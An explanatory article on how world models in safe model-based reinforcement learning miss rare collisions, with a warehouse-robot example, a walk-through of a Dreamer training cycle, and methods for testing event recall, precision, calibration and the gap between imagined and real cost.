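# Training world models to predict rare, safety-critical events in model-based reinforcement learning

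## How a world model learns, and how it loses a rare event

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions by trial and error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026), a textbook, treats it as a framework for making decisions in sequence when consequences are delayed and information is limited. In model-based reinforcement learning, the program also learns a world model, a simulator of its surroundings that predicts what will follow from an action. The program can then practise in the simulator, where mistakes cause no real damage. The world model learns from recorded experience, but the events that matter most for safety, such as collisions and falls, rarely appear in that record, so the model can predict nearly everything else correctly and still miss them.

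### Reward, cost and the limit on cost

The agent is the program that makes decisions, and the environment is its surroundings. At each time step, the environment is in some state. The agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that measures progress on the task. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy. Training changes the policy to increase the total of future rewards. Later rewards count slightly less in this total, because each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, a little below 1, for every time step of delay.

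Take a warehouse robot that carries parcels between shelves, on a floor it shares with people and forklifts. Each delivered parcel brings a reward. A designer could subtract a penalty whenever the robot hits something, but would then have to decide in advance how many parcels a collision is worth. Research on safe reinforcement learning often keeps the two quantities apart. The environment returns a separate number, the cost, which here is 1 on a step with a collision and 0 on every other step. Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, state the resulting problem as a constrained Markov decision process. The task is to find the policy π that solves

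$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma_c^{t} c_t\Big] \le d .$$

Here r and c are the reward and the cost at step t, d is the limit, and cost may have its own discount factor. Because the limit applies to an expected value, very different patterns of collisions can meet it. Leaving discounting aside, a robot meets a limit of 0.1 collisions per shift whether it has one collision every ten shifts or ten collisions in one shift out of a hundred.

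Model-free methods adjust the policy directly from what happened in the environment, so every improvement needs new steps in that environment. Model-based methods use those steps to fit a world model and then improve the policy on simulated experience, which can greatly reduce the number of real steps needed. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) compared a world-model learner with two model-free methods on simulated StarCraft battles under a limit on casualties. In the median configuration, the stronger model-free method needed ten to twenty times as many interactions to match the world-model learner's casualties and win rate. With fifty times as many interactions, the model-free method did better on both measures in 18 of 24 configurations. The world model's advantage was therefore that it needed fewer steps in the real system. This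 matters a good deal for a robot whose mistakes damage goods and injure people, although Latyshev and colleagues warn that an inaccurate model can itself lead to catastrophic failures.

An agent can use its world model to compare candidate plans before each action, or it can train a policy on simulated trajectories and then act without the model. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), points out that such a policy can retain the model's biases even after the agent stops using the model.

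### One training cycle of a Dreamer agent

Several safe world-model agents build on Dreamer, a line of agents that learn from simulated trajectories. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presented the third generation, DreamerV3, which trains in a repeating cycle.

The agent acts in the real environment with its current policy and stores each step in a replay buffer, which holds past experience. Each step contains the observation, the action, the reward and, in a safe variant, the cost. The observation is the sensor data, which usually doesn't capture the full state. For example, a forward camera doesn't show what is behind the robot. DreamerV3 keeps up to five million steps in its buffer. For each update, it draws a batch of 16 sequences of 64 consecutive steps, taking the newest experience first and filling the rest of the batch uniformly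 at random from the buffer.

The world model compresses each observation and the history before it into a latent state with two parts. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, computes the deterministic part h from the previous latent state and action. The stochastic part z represents what the history doesn't determine, such as whether somebody has just stepped out from behind a shelf.

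The model has two distributions over z. The posterior, q(z | h, o), uses the current observation o, so if the camera shows a person, the latent state can record one. The prior, p(z | h), predicts z from history alone. Training pulls the prior towards the posterior, so that the model gets better at predicting what the camera is about to show. A simulated future has no camera images, so the model has to rely on the prior.

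Small networks called heads read the latent state. One reconstructs the observation, another predicts the reward, and a third predicts whether the episode continues. DreamerV3 has no head for cost, which Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, added to the same architecture. With a cost head in place, the training loss has the general form

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t} \Big( \beta_o L_{\text{observation}} + \beta_r L_{\text{reward}} + \beta_c L_{\text{cost}} + \beta_{\text{KL}}\, D_{\text{KL}}(q_t \,\|\, p_t) \Big).$$

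The β are fixed weights. The observation, reward and cost terms measure how badly the heads reproduce the recorded values. The final term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the prior is from the posterior and is zero when they coincide. Dreamer agents use two copies of this term, one that changes only the prior and one that changes only the posterior. DreamerV3 gives the first a weight of 1 and the other 0.1, while SafeDreamer uses 0.5 and 0.1. The posterior's copy has the smaller weight because a posterior that discards information becomes very easy to predict, which lowers the divergence but makes the latent state useless. To guard further against this, DreamerV3 stops reducing the divergence once it is below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits).

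The program then simulates experience, starting from latent states in the replayed batch. At each step, the policy picks an action, the recurrent network updates h, the prior supplies the next z, and the heads supply reward and cost. Both DreamerV3 and SafeDreamer repeat this loop for 15 steps to produce an imagined rollout. SafeDreamer's batches hold 1,024 steps, like DreamerV3's, but in 64 sequences of 16. If every step serves as a starting point, one round produces 15,360 imagined steps.

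Each rollout covers only fifteen steps, so a network called the critic estimates the total reward beyond its end, and a cost critic does the same for cost. The policy then shifts towards actions that led to more imagined reward, and less imagined cost, than the critics had estimated. The agent then acts in the real environment with the updated policy, adds the new steps to the buffer, and repeats the cycle.

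In DreamerV3, the policy network trains only on imagined trajectories. The critic also trains on replayed trajectories, with a smaller loss weight of 0.3. A real collision therefore affects the policy mainly through the world model. If the model does not reproduce collisions, the policy trains in an imagined warehouse without them.

### The base rates of the warehouse robot

If the robot collides on 1 step in 2,000, a buffer of 1,000,000 steps holds 500 collision steps. A batch of 16 sequences, each 64 steps long, has 1,024 steps and contains 0.51 collision steps on average. If each step's collision risk is independent of the others, the chance that a batch contains no collisions is (1 − 1/2,000)^1,024, or about 60%.

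Real collisions may well come in runs of consecutive steps, because a robot wedged against a shelf stays there for a while. If the same 500 collision steps form 100 runs of five, about nine batches in ten contain no collision.

Drawing more batches does not change the proportion of collisions in the training data. In DreamerV3's settings for the full Atari benchmark, each stored step is used in training about 32 times. At that rate, the robot's million steps would yield about 32 million training steps. About 16,000 of these would show a collision, which is still 1 in 2,000, and all of them would be drawn from the same 500 collisions.

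A cost head that always outputs zero is right on 99.95% of steps and has a mean squared error of 0.0005. Both figures would look excellent in most prediction tasks, but the head misses all 500 collisions. Measuring the loss in log-probabilities does not help much. A head that assigns every step a collision probability of 1 in 2,000, whether the aisle is clear or a crash is imminent, has an average loss of about 0.0043 nats per step. A perfect head would have zero loss, so it would improve on this by only that amount.

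### Four places where the event is lost

Information about a warehouse collision can be lost at four stages before it reaches the policy. The collision may be absent from the data, outweighed in the training loss, missing from the latent state, or dropped during the imagined rollout. The distinction matters because a remedy for one of these problems can leave the others unchanged.

The simplest case is an event that is absent from the data. The 500 recorded collisions do not cover everything that can go wrong. Perhaps 450 are scrapes along shelving and 50 are bumps into parked trolleys, and none involves a person kneeling in the aisle. The cost head can only extrapolate to the kneeling person, and no term in the training loss penalises it for confidently predicting zero cost there. Training the policy cannot make up for this later. Shmueli and Shperberg construct a one-step problem in which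 the cost head predicts zero cost for an unsafe action. The multiplier, the learned weight that sets how much predicted cost counts against reward, then grows without bound while the policy stays unsafe, because a predicted cost of zero remains zero however large the multiplier becomes.

Even if the buffer contains the right collisions, they can count for too little in the loss. A 64 × 64 colour image, the input in one of SafeDreamer's racing tasks, consists of 12,288 numbers, and the observation term adds up the errors on all of them. The cost is a single number, and SafeDreamer gives the observation, reward and cost terms a weight of 1.0 each. For the robot, a perfect cost head could lower the loss by only 0.0043 nats. An improvement of less than a millionth of a nat on each image value, for example from rendering the concrete floor slightly better, would lower the total loss just as much.

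Image errors compete with cost errors only in the encoder and the recurrent network, which all the heads share. The cost head's own weights receive their gradient from the cost term alone. The cost term has its own imbalance, because uneventful steps outnumber collisions by 1,999 to 1, and the 60% of batches without a collision all push the head's output towards zero.

The latent state can also miss a collision because compression discards the details needed to predict it. Suppose the forks of a parked forklift stick out into the aisle at ankle height. They cover perhaps 10 of the camera image's 4,096 pixels, and on most trips they don't affect whether the parcel arrives. A latent state without the forks can reconstruct almost the whole image and predict the reward correctly, but the cost head reads only the latent state, so it cannot recover them. Wang and colleagues describe the general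 problem that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a variable the agent needs to choose safely. The compression is also severe, since SafeDreamer's stochastic state has 48 variables with 48 classes each, which is at most 268 bits of new information per step.

In Dreamer, the image appears to be the main influence on which details the model keeps. Hafner and colleagues blocked the learning signals one at a time and found that performance depended mostly on reconstructing the observations, and less on predicting reward and value. Shmueli and Shperberg argue that without a cost head, training does not push the latent state to encode cost.

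World models can lose small objects even when the task depends on them. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) reproduced five world-model agents, froze their models and let an independently trained controller play inside them. In DreamerV3's simulation the ball disappeared. In TWISTER's, contacts between ball and paddle went wrong, and in Simulus's, the ball reversed direction for no reason. Lu and colleagues suspect that small objects that matter to the task get too little learning signal. They had one training run per agent and judged the trajectories by eye, so the result shows that such failures occur but not how often. If a model can lose the ball, which is in play for much of a game of Pong, it is more likely to lose the forklift's forks, which are small and seldom in view.

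Finally, the model can lose a rare event during an imagined rollout, even if the latent state is accurate at the start. Suppose the robot's camera has just captured a worker half hidden by a shelf, and the posterior has encoded her. Four imagined steps later, the prior, which gets no new image to correct it, no longer represents her, and the simulated robot drives through the spot where she is standing. Wang and colleagues note that such errors can accumulate over a trajectory, and that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Here, training will steer the policy towards the worker's aisle because the model predicts a clear shortcut. In tests on two tasks, Shmueli and Shperberg found that imagined cost was about a third below real cost, and that the cost heads accounted for little of the difference.

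Rollouts can miss a collision even if the model contains no error. Suppose the model correctly gives the worker a 2% chance of stepping from behind the shelf into the robot's path during the next 15 steps. Sixteen independently sampled rollouts will all miss this event in 72% of cases. *StressDream* (2026) reports this effect for a video world model of a simple simulated car that had to keep out of a circular danger zone. Random sampling produced plausible futures but often missed rare possible failures, even with several samples. Rollouts can also be too short to reach a collision. At ten decisions per second, 15 steps cover only 1.5 seconds, so a collision three seconds away enters the calculation only if the cost critic has learned to predict it.

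The ordinary training cycle tends to hide such faults. When Lu and colleagues trained a new policy from scratch inside the frozen DreamerV3 model, it scored −20.9 in the real game, against −5.5 for the original agent and a worst possible score of −21. Their explanation is that a poor simulator is normally good enough for training because fresh experience keeps correcting it around the agent's current behaviour. They tested this by freezing the models midway through training while the policies went on learning. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, but Simulus did not, so the explanation seems to be partly right. This is a problem for the warehouse robot, because its model is corrected for failing to predict a collision only after the collision happens.

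Newer models may do better on this point. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, says that earlier world models could not accurately predict how objects interact in complex environments, and claims that their successor, Dreamer 4, simulates such interactions. A collision is one such interaction, but a model that simulates everyday contact better still needs examples of harmful contact to learn from.

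### Learning the event without causing it

The basic conflict is that learning to predict collisions seems to require having them. More generally, Latyshev and colleagues argue that an accurate world model requires encounters with potentially unsafe states, while avoiding those states perfectly requires complete knowledge of the hazards beforehand. The constrained formulation allows a compromise, since setting the limit d above zero permits some violations during training. According to Latyshev and colleagues, this makes the final policy less safe, so d has to be large enough to allow exploration but small enough to keep the final policy acceptably safe.

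Collision data becomes scarcer as the policy improves. Suppose the robot's collision rate falls tenfold, to 1 step in 20,000. After another million steps replace the old data, the buffer holds 50 collisions instead of 500, and about 95% of batches contain none. The model must still predict collisions, but it has a tenth as many examples to learn from. Collision data can also come from simulators or existing logs, so avoiding collisions does not necessarily prevent the model from learning to predict them.

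More data would not remove all of the robot's uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, such as the absence of the kneeling person from the buffer, and would shrink with more examples. Uncertainty from randomness in the environment would remain. Even a model trained on a million similar scenes may be unable to predict whether a worker will step out from behind a shelf in the next second.

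## Testing whether the model predicts the event

Ordinary training scores do not show whether a world model predicts collisions. Reward can rise and the total loss can fall while the cost head outputs zero on every step. Checking for this requires a separate test on episodes held out of training. It is best to write the test before training starts, because anyone who defines "collision" after seeing the results can pick the definition that makes the model look good.

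### The event and the warning time

The event needs a definition that a program can apply to a log. For the warehouse robot, a collision could be any contact that trips the bumper switch. Contact alone gives few examples, so a designer may want to include near misses. Qu, Chen and Labi (2026) included them in *Jev with Foresight*, which uses a simulated car. The car's world model predicts how nearby vehicles will move over the next two seconds for each action the car could take. They labelled an action dangerous if it brought the time to collision below 1.5 seconds. Time to collision is how long two vehicles would take to hit each other at their current speeds. The US Federal Highway Administration's conflict model uses the same threshold. A model can recognise close following and still fail to predict contact, so Qu and colleagues also reported recall for collisions alone.

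The warning time is how far ahead the model must predict the event for the robot to prevent it. Suppose the robot drives at 1.2 metres per second, brakes at 1 metre per second squared, and takes 0.2 seconds to process an image and start braking. It then needs 1.4 seconds to stop, which is 14 steps at ten decisions per second. If the model predicts a collision only five steps ahead, braking could soften the impact but would not prevent it.

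The test should count only the first step of each collision. If the robot stays wedged against a shelf for five steps, the log records one collision as five collision steps. A model that never predicts contact in advance, but detects it once it has begun, would get the last four steps right and reach a recall of 80%. *SafeDriveVLA* (2026) takes a similar precaution with a driving world model. It applies a hazard detector to 5,095 clips that start without a hazard, so a correct detection cannot come from a hazard already present in the first frame.

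### Setting episodes aside

Consecutive camera frames are nearly identical. If a random tenth of all steps went into the test set, most test frames would have a near-copy in the training set, recorded a tenth of a second earlier or later. Each episode should therefore stay within one set. Where several episodes share a shift and a shelf layout, keeping the whole shift together is safer. Qu and colleagues, for instance, split their recorded highway traffic by vehicle. A third set, the validation set, is for choosing the alarm threshold and the model checkpoint, so that the test set stays untouched until the end.

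The policy that collected the test data also matters. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores its cost model on 30,000 steps of random exploration in a simulated maze. Random exploration produces clumsy collisions, while a trained policy moves faster and runs into danger in other places, so a good score on random data may not carry over to the trained policy. Qu and colleagues repeated their test on the states that their own car reached while using the predictions. In replayed highway traffic the result did carry over, with the model missing 7.9% of dangerous actions in those states and 7.3% in the held-out episodes.

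### Recall and precision at the robot's base rate

Event recall is the share of real events that the model predicts, and precision is the share of alarms that turn out to be real events. An alarm here is a predicted collision probability above the threshold.

Take a test set of 200,000 steps from the robot. At 1 collision in 2,000 steps, it holds 100 collisions, each one step long for simplicity. A model with 90% recall and false alarms on 1% of safe steps produces these counts:

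| | Collision steps | Safe steps |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 1,999 |
| No alarm | 10 | 197,901 |

Only 90 of the 2,089 alarms are real, a precision of about 4%. In general, with event rate p, recall R and false-alarm rate F,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{pR}{pR + (1-p)F}.$$

For half of its alarms to be real, the model could raise a false alarm on only about 1 in 2,200 safe steps. Whether 4% precision is good enough depends on how the alarms are used. The 200,000 steps are about five and a half hours of driving, so if every alarm stopped the robot, it would stop unnecessarily about every ten seconds. If the predictions only add a penalty during imagined training, the same false alarms make the policy somewhat too cautious.

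Accuracy, the share of steps classified correctly, is not a useful measure here. This model has an accuracy of 99.0%, but a cost head that always outputs zero, and so never predicts the event, has an accuracy of 99.95%.

Precision also depends on how the test defines a positive step. If the label is "a collision within the next 14 steps" instead of "a collision on this step", up to 14 times as many steps are positive, or up to 0.7% of all steps. At 0.7%, with the same recall and false-alarm rate, precision rises to about 39%, although the model may be no better. Precision figures from two tests are therefore comparable only if both tests have the same share of positive steps.

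### Scores that cover every threshold

Lowering the threshold catches more collisions but raises more false alarms. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold, and the area under it summarizes the trade-off in one number. A random ranking of the steps scores about the event rate, here 0.0005, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

The better-known ROC curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate. The area under it, usually called the AUC, is the probability that a random collision step gets a higher score than a random safe step. A random ranking has an AUC of 0.5, however rare collisions are. The robot's model has an AUC of at least 0.89, which sounds excellent, even though 96% of its alarms are false.

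*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports the area under both curves. For real driving data it favours average precision, a common estimate of the area under the precision-recall curve, because it is more sensitive to class imbalance. It also lists precision at recalls of 30%, 50% and 70%, so a designer can see how many false alarms come with finding a given share of collisions. It leaves out 100% recall, where every method's precision is close to the event rate. Presumably the predictor gives the last few collisions such low risk scores that catching them means flagging nearly everything.

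The same work addresses the ties that arise when a predictor gives many samples a score of exactly zero. If the threshold falls among these samples, precision depends on their arbitrary order. The remedy is to compute the expected precision under a random ordering of the tied samples. A cost head that outputs exactly zero on most steps needs the same correction.

*Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* uses the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall at a single threshold. Swapping precision and recall doesn't change the score, so the robot's model, with 90% recall and 4% precision, has the same F1, 0.08, as a model with 4% recall and 90% precision. The second model misses nearly every collision, so precision and recall need to be reported separately.

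### How many collisions the test needs

The estimate of recall rests on the 100 collisions, however many safe steps surround them. If the model flags k of n collisions, and r = k/n, the Wilson interval gives a standard 95% confidence range:

$$\frac{r + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{r(1-r)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96 .$$

If a model predicts 90 of 100 test events, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is about 83% to 94%. If it predicts 9 of 10, the interval is about 60% to 98%, which is too wide to tell a usable model from a poor one.

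The formula assumes the collisions are independent. If the 100 collisions came from 20 incidents, with five nearly identical collisions in each, the test would contain about as much information as 20 collisions, and the interval would widen to about 70% to 97%. The usual remedy is to bootstrap over episodes, which means resampling whole episodes at random many times and recomputing recall each time.

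In Qu and colleagues' main driving test, the car collided in 12 of 500 runs, and nine of the 12 collisions happened in three of the 50 scenes. Treating the runs as independent would give an interval of about 1.4% to 4.1% for the collision rate. Qu and colleagues instead resampled whole scenes and got a wider interval, from 0.6% to 4.8%.

A designer can also add collisions from elsewhere to the test set, such as staged ones with a dummy. This does not distort recall as long as the added collisions resemble real ones, because recall does not depend on the number of safe steps. Precision and calibration do depend on that number, so the designer needs to either measure them on the natural mix of steps or correct them with the formula for precision above.

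### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. A calibration check sorts the test steps into groups by predicted probability and compares the average prediction in each group with the share of steps that were collisions. If the cost head gives 1,000 steps a probability near 4%, about 40 of them should be collisions. If only 20 are, the head overstates the risk twofold in that range. Groups of equal width work badly for rare events, because nearly all steps land in the lowest one. Boundaries at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% spread the steps out better.

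Calibration matters because an imagined rollout adds up the predicted costs. A head that ranks every step correctly but doubles every probability also doubles the cost that the policy trains on. Oversampling collisions during training inflates probabilities in this way, so they need correcting afterward. Recall and precision are still necessary, because a head that assigns the base rate of 1 in 2,000 to every step is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which steps are likely to end in a collision.

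### Average prediction error

Developers often judge a world model by its average error instead. *Reason–Imagine–Act* (2026) reports that its driving model's predicted positions were off by an average of 0.34 metres over one second and 0.85 metres at the end of that second, and concludes that the model is accurate enough to rank candidate actions by risk. The model may be accurate enough, but these averages don't show it, because they mostly reflect uneventful driving and because an error of 0.85 metres is larger than the gap in many near misses.

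Average error can fall as the prediction gets longer. In *SmallWorlds* (2025), a set of simple simulated environments for testing world models, this happened on a task with a spinning object, probably because the object came to rest and was then easy to predict. With collisions, by contrast, there is one hard-to-predict moment in a long stretch of easy ones.

Qu and colleagues measured position error and collision prediction on the same replayed highway traffic. Their world model's median position error after two seconds was 0.56 metres, compared with 0.98 metres for a simple baseline that holds every vehicle's speed and heading constant. The baseline predicted more collisions (95%, compared with 91%), but partly because it also raised more false alarms, on 17% of safe actions compared with 10%. At the world model's false-alarm rate, the baseline would have identified only 85% of dangerous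 actions, compared with the world model's 93%. This comparison at equal false-alarm rates was needed to show that the world model was probably the better predictor of danger.

The direction of a prediction error matters as well as its size. *When World Models Lie* (2026) points out that these errors can make a safety filter either too cautious or, more dangerously, overconfident in unsafe regions. A symmetric measure such as squared error penalizes errors of the same size equally, whichever direction they are in.

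### Repeating the test on imagined states

Posterior states incorporate the current observation, so testing on them shows whether the latent state records the collision and whether the cost head can recover it. The policy trains on imagined states, so those need a separate test. For a held-out collision at step T and a lead of k steps, that test runs as follows.

1. Feed the model the real observations up to step T − k, which gives a posterior state.
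2. Roll the model forward k steps with the recorded actions, drawing the stochastic part of each latent state from the prior.
3. Take the cost head's collision probability at step T, and average it over many rollouts.
4. Do the same for safe steps, and compute recall, false-alarm rate and the area under the precision-recall curve for each k.

The rollout has to use the recorded actions because, with other actions, the robot might have missed the shelf. Recall will usually fall as the number of steps ahead, k, grows, and some of that decline isn't due to model error. If a worker has a 2% chance of stepping out, the correct prediction is 2%, and any threshold low enough to flag it will also flag ordinary aisles. A useful comparison is a direct predictor, a separate classifier that estimates the collision probability k steps ahead from the posterior state and the planned actions, without a rollout.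 If it clearly beats the rollout at the same k, the starting state contained the necessary information and the rollout lost it.

Few published studies report recall by lead time. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) measured it on dashcam footage of 100 real accidents. Each world model received the camera car's actual path and one image, starting about 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 or 0.5 seconds before impact, and people judged by eye whether the generated video contained a collision. Two existing driving models, Vista and GEM, had low recall at all four starting points. Even half a second before impact, Vista generated a collision in 9 of the 100 scenes and GEM in 12. A third model, which the same team had trained partly on accident videos, generated one in 86. The Wilson intervals are about 5% to 16% for Vista and 78% to 91% for the third model, so chance does not explain the difference.

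Long-range uncertainty also doesn't explain the failures at half a second. Most often, the camera car in Vista's and GEM's videos avoided the crash by departing from the input path, for example by slowing down. In another common failure, the other vehicle kept pace with the camera car so that the gap never closed, or the scene froze. These two types of failure accounted for nearly two thirds of the scenes. On routine driving, the third model matched or beat the other two on three standard measures of video realism, so those measures give little indication of a difference this large.

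The third model had an advantage because its training videos came from the same accident collection as the test scenes. It might have learned to associate that style of footage with crashes. The team checked this on 50 uneventful clips from the collection. The model generated a false collision in 8% of them, compared with 2% for Vista and GEM. With so few clips, the confidence interval for the 8% runs from about 3% to 19%. If one such clip in a thousand really led to a crash, a false-alarm rate of 8% would mean that about 1% of the predicted crashes were real.

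Many failures came from ignoring the car's path, so a test should also check that the rollout responds to actions. *SafeDriveVLA* compares rollouts under the true actions with rollouts whose actions are set to zero or mirrored left to right. The true actions gave predictions closer to the reference future at every horizon. A model that failed this check could still predict that collisions happen in an aisle, but it could not predict which manoeuvre avoids them.

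### Obstacle information over 15 imagined steps

In *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026) tested whether latent states retain information about obstacles during a rollout. They trained a world model with recurrent and stochastic parts, like Dreamer's, on 96,000 frames of expert driving in the CARLA simulator. During training, they added a small head that predicts whether an obstacle is present, then froze it and used it as a probe, a classifier that tests what a latent state contains.

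The test used 100 sequences with an obstacle and 100 without. Kwon and colleagues applied the probe to the posterior state at the frame where the car encountered the obstacle. They then rolled the model forward up to 15 steps from that state, using the actions the car's planner had chosen, and applied the probe again. Separation in the table is the difference, in log-odds, between the probe's average output with and without an obstacle.

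| State | AUC | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 0.851 | 4.89 |
| 1 imagined step | 0.788 | 3.59 |
| 5 imagined steps | 0.768 | 3.01 |
| 10 imagined steps | 0.742 | 2.54 |
| 15 imagined steps | 0.707 | 2.11 |

The difference between an AUC of 0.85 and one of 0.71 is large at the low false-alarm rates needed for a rare event. If the probe's outputs for events and non-events followed bell curves of equal width, recall at a 1% false-alarm rate would be about 20% with an AUC of 0.85 and about 6% with an AUC of 0.71.

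Without obstacle coordinates from the simulator, the car avoided none of the three obstacles on its route in three runs, and disagreement within the model's ensemble did not indicate that the coordinates were missing. But Kwon and colleagues removed the coordinates by switching off six obstacle-handling mechanisms at once, so their absence is only one possible reason for the crashes.

Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe was trained on posterior states, so it may do worse on imagined states simply because they look different. They argue that a fixed difference would lower the AUC only at the first step, whereas the AUC kept falling. This is evidence that a fixed difference did not cause the later decline, from 0.788 to 0.707, but a fixed difference could still explain the first drop, which accounts for almost half of the lost separation. Imagined states could also drift further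 from posterior ones with every step, which could explain the later decline. Training a probe on imagined states would settle the matter.

The scene may also have changed, since the car keeps moving during the 15 steps and may have come alongside the obstacle. A fair test would compare step 15 with the posterior state 15 steps later, but the published results contain only the posterior at the start. Kwon and colleagues studied a single trained model and call the work a case study. It shows a good way to run the test and a plausible loss of information in that model.

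### The gap between imagined and real cost

Recall by lead time shows whether the model misses collisions, but not how far the misses shift the total cost that the policy trains on. Shmueli and Shperberg derived an exact expression for that shift. They consider one policy that runs twice from the same distribution of starting states for H steps, once in the real system and once in the world model. The expected discounted costs of the two runs are

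$$J = \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t c_t\Big], \qquad \hat J = \mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t \hat c_t\Big],$$

where ĉ is the cost head's prediction. Let P be the real distribution of the next latent state and P̂ the model's. Let V̂ₖ(x) be the cost that the model predicts over the next k steps from latent state x. It satisfies V̂₀ = 0 and

$$\hat V_k(x) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[\hat c(x,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \hat P}\,\hat V_{k-1}(x')\Big].$$

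The derivation switches from the model to reality one step at a time. Let the real system run for t steps, and let the model predict the cost of the remaining H − t. The discounted prediction is

$$D_t = \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\big[\hat V_{H-t}(x_t)\big].$$

At t = 0 the model predicts everything, so D₀ = Ĵ. At t = H nothing remains to predict, so D_H = 0. The differences between neighbouring terms therefore add up to Ĵ. In D_t, the model supplies both the cost of step t and the next state. In D_{t+1}, the real system has already supplied that next state. Subtracting gives

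$$D_t - D_{t+1} = \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\Big[\hat c + \gamma\big(\mathbb{E}_{\hat P} - \mathbb{E}_{P}\big)\hat V_{H-t-1}\Big].$$

Summing over t gives Ĵ, and subtracting the sum from J gives the result:

$$J - \hat J = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t\big(B_c(t) + \gamma B_V(t)\big),$$

$$B_c(t) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\big[c_t - \hat c\,\big], \qquad B_V(t) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}_{P} - \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\big)\hat V_{H-t-1}\Big].$$

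B_c is the cost head's average error on the current step. B_V is the error in predicted future cost caused by the model predicting the wrong next state. Both are averages over the states the real system visits.

In a two-step example without discounting, the robot turns into an aisle where a half-hidden worker is standing, and on the second step it hits her with probability 0.2. The cost head is correct whenever the latent state includes the worker, but the prior omits her from that state after one step. The imagined cost is then 0 and the real cost is 0.2. The cost head makes no error on real states, so B_c is zero and B_V accounts for the whole gap.

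If the cost head always outputs zero, the gap is still 0.2, but all of it is now in B_c. B_V is zero even if the prior still drops the worker, because the model predicts no future cost from any state. A near-zero B_V therefore rules out a fault in the prior only if the cost head works. Repairing the head may reveal such a fault.

### Why the safety margin was uninformative

The decomposition leads to a guarantee. Suppose the cost head's average error is at most ε_c on every step. Suppose also that the average transition error is at most ε_P, where the transition error is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and P̂ assign to any set of next states. If costs lie in a range of width c_max, the gap is at most

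$$\Delta = A\,\epsilon_c + B\,c_{\max}\,\epsilon_P, \qquad A = 1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{H-1}, \qquad B = \gamma + 2\gamma^2 + \dots + (H-1)\,\gamma^{H-1}.$$

A policy whose imagined cost is at least Δ below a limit also meets that limit in reality, on average over the H steps. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 14 steps, Δ = 13.1 ε_c + 83.2 c_max ε_P. The transition error ε_P has the larger coefficient because one wrong state can make the cost predictions wrong at every later step.

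In practice, the margin Δ was too wide to be useful. The real and imagined costs of 14 steps can never differ by more than 13.1 c_max, and Δ exceeds that whenever ε_P is above 0.16. Shmueli and Shperberg could not establish from their training logs that ε_P was 0.16 or less. One estimate, from the divergence between prior and posterior, gave an upper bound of at least 1.27 on a quantity that cannot exceed 1. A direct estimate of the distance between prior and posterior gave averages of 0.66 to 0.77 per agent. Both estimates overstate the error because the posterior uses the next observation, so it differs from the prior even in a perfect model.

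For the robot, the margin would be useless even with a very good model. With a transition error of 1%, the second term would be 0.83. The real discounted collision cost over 14 steps is 13.1/2,000, or about 0.007, so the margin would be more than a hundred times the cost itself.

### What the measurements found

The gap between imagined and real cost is easier to measure than its bound. Shmueli and Shperberg compared the two over 14 steps in 18 runs, three for each of six settings. The world model predicted too little cost in 17 of them, and the exception had almost no real cost. In the StarCraft battle, where each lost unit adds 1 to the cost, imagined cost was 0.73 and real cost was 1.08, a shortfall of 33%. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that incurs cost above a speed limit, the shortfall was 35% under the learned multiplier. The three runs behind that figure had shortfalls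 of 68%, 23% and 4%, so the average is very uncertain.

The cost heads contributed little to this on average. In the StarCraft battle, their bias was 0.0003 per step, against a real cost of 0.083. The estimate of B_V was 0.063 per step and positive in all three runs, which suggests that the prior was responsible. But these estimates do not add up to the measured gap. With them, the decomposition gives about 0.83 for StarCraft, where the gap was 0.35, and 0.002 for HalfCheetah, where it was 0.020. The identity is exact, but the estimates use the cost critic in place of V̂, and the critic also counts cost beyond the 14 steps. They also use replay data, partly from older policies, in place of the states that the current policy visits. It is therefore reasonable to attribute the gap to the prior in the StarCraft battle, but this is unproven for HalfCheetah.

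To measure the real cost, Shmueli and Shperberg spread each episode's total cost evenly over its steps, which understates the cost of stretches in which several units die at once.

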